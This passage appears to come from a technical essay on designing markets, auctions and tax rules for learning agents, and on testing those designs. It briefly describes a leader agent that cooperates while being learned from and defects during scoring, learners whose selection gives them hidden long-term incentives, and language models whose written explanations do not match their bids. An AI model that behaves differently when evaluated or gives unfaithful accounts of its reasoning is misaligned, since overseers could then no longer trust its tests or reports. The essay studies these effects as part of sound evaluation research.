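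In a fixed environment, this recipe finds the best action as long as the agent keeps trying all of them. In a game, the agent's estimates can go out of date. If it last tried an action while its opponent was cooperating, and the opponent has since begun to defect, its estimate for that action stays wrong until it happens to try the action again. An agent that compares an old estimate with a fresh one can easily choose the wrong action.

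### How two learners come to cooperate

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out what such errors do in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and choose whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally, even if one of them put in nothing. For g = 1.8, the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

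| | Bob invests | Bob keeps his money |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Alice keeps her money** | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Alice earns 0.2 more by keeping her money, whatever Bob does. Keeping it is a dominant strategy for both, so in the only equilibrium both keep their money. The simulated players had no memory of past moves and could not punish each other. Yet when g was high, both invested most of the time.

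They did so in a repeating cycle. With ε = 0.1, half of the random picks fall on the favoured action, so a player tries the other action in 5% of rounds. Discounting adds the same amount to the value of both actions, so the figures below omit it.

1. Both players favour investing and estimate its value at about 3.5. On the rare occasions when one of them keeps the money, it usually earns 3.8. The estimate for keeping creeps upwards and eventually passes the estimate for investing.
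2. Suppose this happens to Alice first, and she starts to keep her money. Bob's investments now earn him only 1.8, and he soon prefers to keep his money too.
3. Both now earn 2 in nearly every round. Their estimates for keeping, which they update in 95% of rounds, fall fast. Their estimates for investing, which they update in only 5%, hardly move.
4. Keeping soon looks worse than investing, and both return to investing at about the same time. Neither has invested alone for long enough to learn how little it earns.

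Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The players explore independently, but each player's payoff depends on both moves, so their estimates rise and fall together. If a player compared the two actions while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed, keeping would always be better by 0.2.

To analyse the cycle, Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps become very small and very frequent, so that the estimates change smoothly. While both players favour investing, the estimates for investing (Q_I) and keeping (Q_K) follow

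dQ_I/dt = α (1 − ε/2) [ r_I + γQ_I − Q_I ]

dQ_K/dt = α (ε/2) [ r_K + γQ_I − Q_K ]

where α is the step size, γ is the discount factor, and r_I and r_K are the average payoffs from each action against the opponent's current behaviour. When both players favour keeping, the two actions swap roles. With ε = 0.1, the estimate for the favoured action adjusts 19 times as fast as the other.

For players who start with identical estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza proved that investment can last only if

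ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.2 this limit is 18%, and at g = 1.8 it is two-thirds. Researchers usually set ε to 0.1 or less. Above the limit, the players end up keeping their money from any starting point. Below it, some starting estimates lead to mutual keeping and others to the cycle. (One passage in the paper has the direction reversed, but the theorem and the plotted limit agree that more exploration ends cooperation.) For g = 1.8, their formula gives the following shares of time in which players in the cycle favour investing:

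| Exploration rate ε | Share of time favouring investment |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% |
| 0.30 | 97% |
| 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.60 | 79% |
| 0.65 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 0% |

The discount factor affects neither the limit nor these shares, so a myopic pair invests as much as a patient one. The proof covers only the case where both agents start with the same estimates. When their estimates start out different, the learning path is chaotic, but the formula still fitted the average behaviour in the simulations reasonably well.

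At ε = 0.1, these learners together earn about 7.0 per round without any incentive payments, a good result for a designer who wants the pair to invest. Players who know the game earn 4, so offering no incentive has a D of about 3.

### Feedback that breaks the link

The cycle depends on the gap between the two learning speeds, and more exploration is only one way to narrow it. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a learner that updates all its actions equally fast will learn to play its dominant strategy, whatever algorithms the other players use. The result covers a broad class of learners, including Q-learning and some versions of multiplicative weights. If the dominant strategy is sometimes only as good as another action, the result holds only if the other players also keep trying all their actions.

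One way to equalise the speeds is to update the estimate for every action after each round, using what that action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. After a round in which both players keep, Alice would lower her estimate for investing towards 1.8 as well as her estimate for keeping towards 2, and investing would no longer look attractive. This also works in many games without dominant strategies. If ruling out inferior actions one after another leaves a single outcome, learners that update this way reach it when they explore only a little.

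In pricing, the same cycle harms a designer who wants low prices. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2. The cheaper one serves the whole market, equal prices split it, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns 0. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. Charging 0.5 is therefore dominant. Sellers that update only their estimate for the price they charged can still settle at 2, depending on their starting estimates. Sellers that update their estimates for both prices always end at 0.5.

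Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, is about 3.1 at the low price and 0.5 at the high one. A platform that tested this market only with sellers of the second kind would expect a surplus of 3.1 but could get 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory also explains earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which sellers chose among 100 prices and the same difference in updating determined whether they colluded.

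Coupling does not hurt every designer. In another example by Banchio and Mantegazza, two advertisers choose which of three search keywords to bid on. An advert always gets a click when shown for the advertiser's own brand name, but only 60% of the time for a neutral keyword and 20% for the rival's name. Bidding on all three is the dominant strategy. In 18 of 50 simulations, however, both advertisers learned not to bid on each other's names, which raised each one's payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

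Banchio and Mantegazza treat splitting the market as anticompetitive, but by their own assumptions the auctioneer would also gain, collecting about 2.8 per round instead of 2.4. Their auction ranks bids without regard to clicks, so it often gives a brand name to the advertiser whose adverts attract few clicks. This no longer happens when the advertisers split the market.

An auctioneer can supply the missing feedback. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that for every mechanism in which truthful reporting is dominant, it is enough to tell each agent afterwards what it would have received and paid under each alternative report. Less revealing feedback is not enough. In a single-item auction, the feedback amounts to the lowest bid that would have won, which Google already gives bidders in its display-advertising auctions. The feedback helps only if the bidders' algorithms use it, which the auctioneer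 does not control.

### Training a platform against learning sellers

A platform can also try to prevent high prices by choosing which sellers to show buyers, as Amazon does with its "buy box". Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained such a display rule against Q-learning sellers. These sellers set prices based on the previous round's prices, so they can learn to punish a price cut, and spontaneous coupling can also arise between them.

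Their method, the *Stackelberg POMDP*, places the sellers' whole learning process inside the platform's environment. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a learning problem for one agent that sees only part of the situation. Each training episode has two phases. In the first, the sellers learn under the platform's current rule, and the platform receives no reward. In the second, the sellers stop learning, and the platform receives the resulting consumer surplus as its reward. The platform then adjusts its rule, and the sellers start learning again.

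In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) proved that a policy that solves this one-agent problem is also the best rule to commit to, given the specified learning procedure. The result holds only if the rule responds to each observation the same way in both phases. To show why, they let a leader in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma see which phase it was in. The leader promised to cooperate while the other player was forming its response, then defected during scoring. It earned 0 per round, while leaders without this information earned −0.8.

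The platform earns no reward in the first phase, but its decisions there determine what the sellers learn, so training must also credit those decisions for the reward that comes later. In a small test game with a maximum score of 1, a leader trained this way scored 0.99, while one trained only on the scoring phase scored 0.01.

Brero and colleagues used two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit and five evenly spaced prices: 0.95, 1.2375, 1.525, 1.8125 and 2.1. Consumer surplus in their model is

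¼ ln(1 + Σ e^(4(2 − pᵢ)))

where pᵢ is seller i's price and the sum runs over the sellers on display. Surplus rises when prices fall and when buyers have more sellers to choose from.

The platform could either show every seller priced below a fixed threshold or let the threshold depend on the prices the sellers had just posted. After about 1,000 episodes, both rules brought surplus close to its maximum, slightly above 0.94. The platform showed both sellers, and both charged 1.2375, the lowest price above cost.

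The two hand-made rules in the comparison, which Johnson and colleagues designed in earlier work, show only one seller at a time. One picks the cheaper seller, and the other also takes past prices into account. Both did better than an open market, and the second did better than the first. But under the surplus formula, a platform that shows one seller can reach at most about 0.77 unless that seller sells at a loss. Part of the learned rules' advantage therefore comes from giving buyers a choice.

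Brero and colleagues also trained a platform without the two-phase method, rewarding it at every step while the sellers learned. This version did not beat the better hand-made rule. The platform also had to keep its rule fixed within each episode, because when it kept randomising its decisions, the sellers could not learn a good response and the resulting rules did no better than the hand-made ones.

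### Sellers that were still exploring

In each episode, the sellers learned for 50,000 steps. Their exploration rate started at 1 and fell as e^(−t/100,000), where t is the number of steps, so it was still about 0.61 at the end. Brero and colleagues then set it to zero for the 30 scoring steps and reset it to 1 at the start of the next episode.

Over the learning phase, the sellers explored at an average rate of 79%. Each seller mostly learned to price against a rival that chose at random, which left little opportunity for collusion to develop. In the investment game with g = 1.8, exploration at this rate would rule out lasting cooperation. That limit does not apply exactly to the pricing game, but the scores are still weak evidence of what happens once exploration fades. Brero and colleagues scored the hand-made rules after the sellers had converged, so those rules were tested on sellers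 with more opportunity to collude.

The paper describes the switch to zero exploration as a way to save computing time and argues that longer learning phases would have the same effect. Each learning phase would have had to last about 460,000 steps, nine times its actual length, for exploration to fall to 1% on its own.

Their equilibrium theorem largely removes this concern for the fixed threshold. They prove that setting the threshold just above cost brings consumer surplus as close to its maximum as desired. If the threshold is below the price that ordinary competition would produce, a seller earns more as it raises its price toward the threshold, but nothing if it goes above it. The only equilibrium over any finite number of rounds is therefore for both sellers to charge exactly the threshold.

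The theorem assumes that sellers can choose any price, but the argument is even simpler when they have only five to choose from. A threshold that admits 1.2375 and excludes 1.525 leaves only one profitable price. Each seller earns 0.116 per round when both charge it. If they took turns staying out of the market, each would average 0.113, so even patient sellers have no reason to collude. Any seller that can find the profitable price will behave as the platform wants, and D is close to zero despite the shortcut in training.

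The theorem gives no such assurance for a threshold that varies with the posted prices, so tests on other kinds of seller would be more informative here. Brero and colleagues also trained the platform with sellers that restarted their exploration at random times, on average once per episode, and it again found nearly optimal rules. But these sellers used the same learning algorithm, and the reported scores came from ordinary episodes without random restarts. The experiment is evidence that the training method can cope with irregular sellers. It did not test how a finished rule would perform with sellers that plan ahead or learn in another way.

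### Changed costs and sellers that hide them

Brero and colleagues tested rules trained at a cost of 1 on sellers with higher costs, 1.38 and 1.67. Under the fixed threshold, consumer surplus fell to zero because no seller could get on display without making a loss. The rule would fail in the same way with any competent seller, because the failure comes from the change in payoffs and not from how the sellers learn.

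A threshold that depends on posted prices did much better, provided that its training included unexpected prices. Brero and colleagues replaced the sellers' prices with random ones in 40% of scoring steps. The resulting rule showed expensive sellers more readily and handled higher costs, while still limiting collusion among Q-learners at the original cost. But because the rule responds only to prices, low-cost sellers might gain by charging what high-cost sellers would charge, hiding their costs much as the patient buyer hid its value from the bisecting seller.

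Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a platform directly on this problem. Both sellers had a cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the platform did not know which. They also removed the shortcut in exploration. The sellers chose among 15 prices and learned until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

The strongest competitor was a hand-made rule that shows both sellers if neither charges more than 1.31. Otherwise, it shows only the cheaper seller, or both if their prices are equal, but never a seller that charges more than 1.55. Gerstgrasser and colleagues chose the two limits by testing every possible pair.

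| Consumer surplus | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Tuned hand-made rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The learned rules have a lower mean than the hand-made rule because five training runs ended with averages under 0.58. The best learned rules reached 0.755.

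Gerstgrasser and colleagues examined one of these rules closely, and its small advantage depended on exploration. When costs were low, all 25 pairs of test sellers settled at 1.31 under the learned rule, compared with 20 of 25 under the hand-made one, where the other five pairs settled at 1.47 or 1.55. The two rules make the same decision whenever the sellers' prices are equal, and under both, a seller loses by moving away from 1.31 while the other stays there. The rules differ only for some unequal price pairs, which sellers encounter mainly while exploring. In those cases, the learned rule's decisions steer Q-learners more reliably towards the lower price. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether other learning algorithms would respond similarly.

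Sellers that plan ahead could erase a much larger gain. Suppose costs are low and both sellers charge 1.55, as high-cost sellers would. By the demand model, each earns 0.254 per round instead of 0.152 at 1.31. Under the hand-made rule, a seller can earn at most 0.421 by undercutting the other, and only for one round. If the sellers agree to return to 1.31 permanently after any undercutting, both do better by staying at 1.55 as long as their discount factor exceeds about 0.62, and the Q-learners had a discount factor of 0.95.

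Surplus would then be 0.643 at both costs, no better than under the fixed threshold, which gives the hand-made rule a D of at least 0.09. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test such sellers. Their learned rule also shows both sellers at 1.55, so it rewards hiding low costs in the same way, but it treats unequal prices differently, which could change how much an undercutting seller gains.

### The AI Economist's training schedule

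A display rule in the Stackelberg POMDP stays fixed while the sellers learn. In the simulated economy of *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues instead trained the tax planner and the workers at the same time, each with its own neural network, so each had to learn while the other's behavior kept changing.

Zheng and colleagues stabilised this process with a schedule they call a curriculum. The workers first learned without labour costs or taxes. Labour costs then rose gradually, followed by taxes. They also used *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to a learner's objective. The planner's bonus was large at first, so the workers experienced a wide range of nearly random tax rates. As the bonus shrank, the planner began to choose rates deliberately, after roughly 30 million training steps. If the bonus shrank too quickly, the planner failed to improve,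 partly because the workers' poor decisions distorted its reward. The workers had their own bonus, which kept them exploring throughout.

Zheng and colleagues say they needed the schedule because a worker that faces high taxes and labour costs before it has learned to earn money may stop working, and then never discover that work could pay. The same tax can produce a busy economy or an idle one, depending on what the workers learned first. With this schedule, the tax planner is trained mainly on workers that already know how to earn.

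In simple economies with a single decision per worker, the planner found nearly the same tax schedule as economist Emmanuel Saez's theoretical optimum. In the larger economy, where workers gather materials, trade and build houses, it beat a tax based on Saez's formula on the product of equality and productivity, by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The workers also planned ahead. High earners learned to shift income between tax years to pay less, and the planner still outperformed the Saez tax.

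Repeated runs in the same economy also produced similar tax schedules. The typical distance between two tax schedules from the same economy was 0.15, compared with 0.57 for those from different economies. The results are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a particular run. But all the runs used the same kind of learner and the same training schedule, so the tax schedules may still depend on how the agents learn.

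The headline scores are averages from the end of training, so they come from workers that had adapted alongside the planner, not from newly trained workers facing a frozen tax. The project's 2020 preprint also reported a trial with people recruited online. In that trial, a learned tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez tax, though it had been clearly better in simulation. It also did better than the Saez tax on a welfare measure that favours low earners. The lead seen in simulation could have disappeared for several reasons, because people differ from simulated workers in skills and motives as well as in how they learn.

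Yang and colleagues rebuilt the AI Economist from its published description to compare it with MetaGrad. They also used a curriculum, gradually raising the maximum tax rate after the first, tax-free phase. In their version, the AI Economist's planner achieved high social welfare for a period during training but finished no better than the fixed US federal tax rates. It taxed each of the three lowest income brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled worker stopped gathering materials. Yang and colleagues suspect that introducing a tax planner suddenly made learning less stable, and they note that the schedule's extra settings are hard to tune.

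Yang and colleagues did not replicate the original experiments exactly. They used a smaller map and episodes of 100 steps instead of 1,000, so each tax period lasted 10 steps, and they trained only four times. They also had a rival method to promote, although they report tuning all methods equally. In the original experiments, the lead over the federal rates was not statistically significant in one of the ten-worker economies. The different outcomes could come from the economy, the training schedule or the planner's settings. To find out how much the workers' training mattered, researchers would have to freeze the taxes from each study and train new workers under them from scratch.

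## Testing a mechanism on agents that learn or plan differently

A designer can catch many of these failures before deployment by freezing the finished mechanism and running other agents under it, with the payoffs and environment unchanged. The designer also needs a benchmark, such as the payoff from the best simple fixed rule. Five tests check for different kinds of dependence.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Measured | What a failure means |
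|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agents | Mechanism and learning rule | Random seed | Designer's payoff in each run | The result relied on agents that had adapted alongside the designer, or on luck |
| Altered learner | Mechanism and the rest of the learning rule | Discount factor, step size, exploration, memory or starting policy | Change in the designer's payoff | The result depends on that property |
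| Long search | Mechanism and the other agents' policies | One agent's policy, after long training | That agent's gain | The intended behaviour is not a best response |
| Payoff over time | Mechanism and agents | Length of the run | Designer's payoff in each period | The designer profits from a transition that will end |
| Written rule | Mechanism and payoffs | Agents that read the rule and plan from it | Designer's payoff and the agents' choices | The result needs agents that learn by trial and error, or the readers misunderstood the rule |

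When a mechanism fails on new agents, their payoffs help explain why. If the designer earns less but the new agents earn more than the training agents did, the new agents have found a better response, and other self-interested agents may find it too. If both sides earn less, the new agents may have learned badly or failed to coordinate.

The first test needs more than a handful of runs. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran 25 pairs of sellers under a hand-made display rule, five pairs settled at higher prices than the rest. A designer who ran only five pairs would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no higher-priced pairs. Even after 25 successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

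New agents that learn like the old ones tend to reach the same equilibrium, even if a worse one exists. The designer can test whether agents would stay in a worse equilibrium by starting them all in the worst one it knows of, such as mutual defection in a Stag Hunt.

Changing one property at a time identifies the cause of a failure, but some failures appear only when two properties change together. A higher discount factor makes little difference to an agent that cannot observe how the designer responded to its earlier actions. A buyer can exploit the bisecting seller only if it is patient and can notice that rejections lead to lower prices. The designer should therefore also test a patient agent that sees the whole history.

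### The free-fall contract under test

In the three-effort example, the best fixed contract earns the designer an average of 1/3 per round over a long run. The free-fall contract earns more with mean-based agents but fails the other tests.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New mean-based agents | Designer earns 5/12 | Passes |
| Shorter memory (myopic Q-learner, step size 0.01) | Designer earns at most about 1/6 | Fails |
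| Different discount factors, for an agent that responds to the current contract | Designer earns 1/6 at any discount factor | Fails, but not because of patience |
| Long search for a best response | Agent gains 1/12 by stopping work at the switch | Fails |
| Payoff over time | 1/3 before the switch, 1/2 after it, nothing after round T | Fails, because the gain ends |
| Agent that reads the contract and plans | Designer earns 1/6 | Fails |

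The Q-learner's estimate for medium effort starts at about 1/6 and moves 1% of the remaining distance towards −1/6 in each unpaid round. It turns negative after about 70 rounds, no matter how long the designer paid before.

Under the fixed contract, a share barely above 1/3 leaves the agent almost indifferent between medium effort and none, so a learner with slightly wrong estimates may stop working. Any contract that pays the bare minimum has this problem.

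### Contracts checked on new agents

Ivanov and colleagues, whose contracts for the coin-collecting game appeared earlier, built their experiments around this problem. In each situation, their program picks an action to recommend and then finds the cheapest payments that satisfy

E[b | recommended action] + Q̄(recommended action) ≥ E[b | a] + Q̄(a)

for every alternative action a. Here b is the payment and Q̄ is what the agent expects to earn apart from the immediate payment. If the recommended action needs a payment at all, the cheapest one leaves the agent indifferent between that action and some alternative. Ivanov and colleagues point out that even a slight error can then change the agent's choice and sharply reduce the designer's payoff.

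In their Prisoner's Dilemma example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the other player gets nothing. The designer pays 1 to each player if both cooperate and 2 to a lone cooperator. Cooperating then earns 4 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, the same as defecting, so an agent has no reason to prefer cooperation.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore separated training from validation. The program could use the agents' estimated values during training, but during validation the agents were new and the program had no access to their estimated values.

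The first experiment used randomly generated projects with ten levels of decisions between high and low effort. High effort produced the good outcome 90% of the time, and low effort produced it 10% of the time. These projects were small enough to test the contracts on an *oracle*, an agent that computes its exact best response. The designer earned about 2% less than the optimum, even though the program recommended the right action in only about 90% of situations. The errors were probably in situations that rarely arose or mattered little.

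The second experiment used the *Coin Game*, in which each agent earns 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for collecting one of the other agent's colour. The pair does best if each agent leaves the other's coins alone. Ivanov and colleagues could not compute an exact best response in this game, so they trained new agents from scratch with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values.

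On a 7 × 7 grid, total rewards matched those of fully cooperative agents, and the designer distributed just over 30% of that total. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which gave each agent a constant share of the total, did much worse.

They also ran a version of the long-search test. They fixed one agent's policy and compared what the other earned from its own learned policy with what it would have earned by following the recommendations. In one case the fixed agent followed the recommendations, which tests for an equilibrium. In the other it used its own learned policy, which tests whether following the recommendations is best even against an agent that deviates. On the large grid, agents gained almost nothing on average from using their learned policies in either case.

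### When the agents needed extra payments

The same method failed validation on a 3 × 3 grid with shorter games, although that looks like the easier problem. In training, payments of about 30% had again seemed to be enough, but the new agents fell short of the cooperative total and did no better than under the constant-share scheme. They still gained almost nothing by deviating from the recommendations when their opponent followed them, so a designer who checked only for an equilibrium would have missed the problem. When the opponent used its own learned policy, however, they found policies that earned 5 to 10% more than following the recommendations did.

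Ivanov and colleagues suspect a shortcut in training. Their program treated each agent as either following or ignoring the recommendations for a whole game. The new agents could follow them in some situations and deviate in others.

Ivanov and colleagues' remedy was *nudging*, which means paying slightly more than the calculated minimum. They raised the payments by 10% of total rewards. The new agents then reached the cooperative total, followed the recommendations about 90% of the time instead of 80%, and no longer gained by deviating. The constant-share scheme still fell short, even with its budget raised to match.

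Their theory gives the size of nudge that guarantees compliance. Suppose the program's estimate of the agent's value for each action is wrong by at most E. The estimate may be E too high for the recommended action and E too low for an alternative, so the recommended action must look better by at least 2E. If the designer can see the action, this costs at most 2E per decision. If the designer sees only outcomes, the cost is at most 2E divided by how much the recommended action raises the probability of the rewarded outcome. In the ten-level projects, this increase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the bound is 2.5E. Errors also accumulate over the remaining steps, so early decisions in a long interaction need larger nudges.

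A nudge of this size protects against errors about a known type of agent. An agent with another discount factor may value later payments so differently that the error exceeds E. The validation in the Coin Game did not cover this case, because the new agents were also deep Q-learners. The 10% increase came after the first validation had failed. If a designer keeps adjusting payments until its test agents comply, those agents in effect become training agents. The designer should therefore reserve some types of learner for a final test.

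### A myopic learner that acts as if it were patient

The altered-learner test assumes that an agent's settings describe how it behaves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the agent's performance, *revealed* if the agent would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* if it is present but not revealed.

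Their main unit test is a Prisoner's Dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Reward this round | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last round** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Defected last round** | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more now and 1 less in the next round. A myopic agent should always defect, which averages −1/2 per round, even though always cooperating would average 0. An agent passes the test if it mostly defects, because it has then not acted on the incentive to invest in its own future.

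A simple policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of zero passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still cared only about its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate had higher rewards at the time of replacement, so they were copied more often.

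A second unit test had the learner predict two random numbers, each averaging zero. Predicting above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary learners predicted zero for both, but learners trained with population-based training often accepted less accurate predictions in the current round to make later ones easier.

Q-learning failed the first unit test even without selection. With a discount factor of zero and 10% exploration, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. The failure closely resembles the spontaneous coupling Banchio and Mantegazza found between two investors, except that the agent's past self replaces the other player. If Banchio and Mantegazza's formula applies here, cooperation can last at exploration rates of up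 to about 29% with these payoffs.

The selection result matters for mechanisms because companies also select software by how well it performs. A retailer might run several versions of a myopic purchasing program and keep the one with the lowest costs. If a supplier's prices respond to past purchases, the retailer may end up keeping a version that lowers later prices by refusing good offers. A designer who expects such selection should also test the mechanism on a population of agents selected this way.

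Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates learners through parallel copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. Swapping nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests shift faster and further. Rotation could also help diagnose why buyers reject good offers. If they stop doing so once they rotate between copies of a seller, they were probably trying to lower their own later prices.

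### Measuring the gain from misreporting

Online advertising gives bidders a practical reason to run such tests, because they cannot inspect the auction's code. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure how much a bidder could gain by misreporting its value v:

IC regret(v) = max over b of E[ u(b) − u(v) ]

where u(b) is its payoff from bidding b. IC regret is zero in an incentive-compatible auction. To estimate it, the bidder randomly divides each day's auctions into equal blocks, bids its true value in one and tries a different bid in each of the others. An algorithm chooses bids that have either done well or had few trials, so the estimate improves faster than with random bids. Feng and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

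Any such search gives a lower bound on the true gain, because it may not include the best strategy. This one compares only single bids, so it would miss a gain from bidding low today to get better prices tomorrow. The size of the gain is also a poor measure of the designer's loss. If the lever game's payment were 0.99 instead of 1.1, A would gain only 0.01 by not pulling, but the designer would lose its entire payoff.

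Gains over time depend on the discount factor, and a designer who cannot try every value can check two conditions instead. Deng (2020), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments*, proved that a repeated auction is incentive compatible for every discount factor if and only if each round is incentive compatible on its own and a truthful bidder's expected payoff in any round does not depend on its earlier bids. The bisecting seller meets the first condition, since a buyer who considers only the current round should accept any price below its value, but it fails the second.

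Deng tests the first condition by multiplying bids at random by 1 − α, 1 or 1 + α. Let û(b) = b·x(b) − p(b), where x(b) is the probability of winning and p(b) the expected payment. This is the payoff the bidder would have if its bid were its true value. In an incentive-compatible auction, û rises with b at the rate x(b), and x(b) never falls as b rises. The averages must therefore satisfy

[ û(v) − û((1 − α)v) ] / α ≤ v·x(v) ≤ [ û((1 + α)v) − û(v) ] / α

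In a first-price auction, the winner pays its bid, so û is always zero. The second inequality then fails as soon as the bidder wins anything.

To test the second condition, the bidder groups its auctions, for example by website and device. For one day it multiplies all bids in each group by a random factor, then goes back to bidding truthfully. If its later payoffs are related to these factors, the seller is using past bids.

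Deng tried both tests on more than 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange, simulating different auctions with one large advertiser's recorded bids. With changes of 5% or 9%, the first test detected an auction that charged a mix of 20% first price and 80% second price. With changes of 1%, the first-price share had to be 40% for the test to detect it. The second test reliably detected *reserve prices* (minimum prices) based on past bids when the factors ranged up to 20% either way, except in a pure first-price auction. A truthful bidder earns nothing in that auction whatever the reserve price, so the dependence on past bids does not affect its payoff. On the day of the changes, the test cost the bidder about 3% of its payoff when the factors ranged up to 20%, and about 8% when they ranged up to 30%.

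Delays make detection harder. When a mechanism used the bidder's average payoff over the previous two days, factors of up to 20% were enough, but with a four-day average the bidder needed 40%. A test shorter than the designer's memory would detect nothing.

*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows that some natural versions of these tests fail. One mistake is to add a fixed amount to every bid. Suppose a seller facing one bidder sees bids of 1 and 2.1 equally often. A reserve price of 2.1 earns 1.05 on average and a reserve of 1 earns 1, so the seller chooses 2.1. If the bidder adds 0.5 to every bid, a reserve of 2.6 earns 1.3 and a reserve of 1.5 earns 1.5, so the seller lowers the reserve from 2.1 to 1.5 even though every bid has risen. Another mistake is to group auctions differently than the seller does, which makes the results inconclusive.

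Sampling can also miss rare violations. Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, studied a tester that can submit any combination of bids and see the result. If a share ε of a mechanism's outcomes would have to change to make it incentive compatible, the tester needs about n/ε queries to detect this for n bidders, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 bidders and ε = 1%, this is on the order of 2,000 queries. But finding a single violation takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries, or about a million for 20 bidders, even if each bidder has only two possible bids. A rare violation does little harm when agents act at random, but an agent that finds one may be able to exploit it every round.

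### Experiments with live bidders

Recorded bids cannot show how other bidders would react to a change. A platform can test this live, for example by running a new auction on part of its traffic and comparing the results with those of the old one. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) found such comparisons biased in unpredictable ways. It traces the bias to bidders, who behave differently under the old rule, the new rule and a mix of the two. Advertisers in both groups also compete for the same advertising space. The results of a mixed trial can therefore differ from how the new rule would perform on its own.

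Early results can also mislead if agents have not yet adapted to the mechanism. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) uses daily revenue data from the ad exchange Xandr to study how bidders learned and prices changed after a move from second-price to first-price auctions. After such a switch, a bidder that keeps bidding its true value pays that full value whenever it wins, so revenue may be high in the first days and fall once bidders learn to bid less. The payoff-over-time test is meant to detect this pattern. The ten-round trial of *The Good Shepherd* with people was too short to rule out such a decline.

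### Agents that read the rule

Language models can respond to a written rule without learning it by trial and error, so a designer can use them to test whether a result holds when agents have no old habits to unlearn. But the models may misread the rule. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested second-price auctions on four older models that could understand the task but still made mistakes: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Each auction had three bidders with random values from $0 to $49.

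All four models bid below their values on average, by amounts ranging from $0.50 for Claude to $5.30 for Gemma, although bidding truthfully is the dominant strategy. Human subjects tend to bid too much in these auctions. The models' most common plan was to bid just under their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not here.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the sealed bids with a rising price at which each bidder only had to decide whether to stay or leave. The allocation and payment rule stayed the same, but the average shortfall fell for every model, in Gemma's case to $0.30. They also kept the sealed bids and added different texts to the instructions:

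| Added text | Average bid error without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| What happens if your bid is above or below the others | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Think about the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Think about what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

The first two texts improved bids in all four models, although the result just misses the usual significance threshold after correction for all twenty texts in the study. The incentives were the same throughout, so a designer who tries only one wording cannot tell whether the rule or its description caused a failure. The agents' payoffs also help identify the cause, because a model that bids too low in a second-price auction hurts itself, whereas a patient buyer benefits from rejecting the bisecting seller's offers.

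The models' explanations were a poor guide to their choices. The text about the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned the worst case from 2% to 43%, but had no clear effect on bids. The first text in the table improved bids, but none of the 600 plans written under it repeated its point. A designer should therefore judge a test by what agents do, even if the agents describe the rule correctly.

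Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models bid close to their true values, so they are better suited to testing how a competent planner would respond, while weaker models can show whether a rule is easy to misunderstand. Both kinds should be new to the mechanism. *LLM Economist* (2025), for example, proposes auditing tax policies on simulated workers, each a language model with a written biography. But it also uses such workers to optimise the taxes, so a convincing audit would need models and biographies that were not used in the optimisation.

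### Agents that suspect a test

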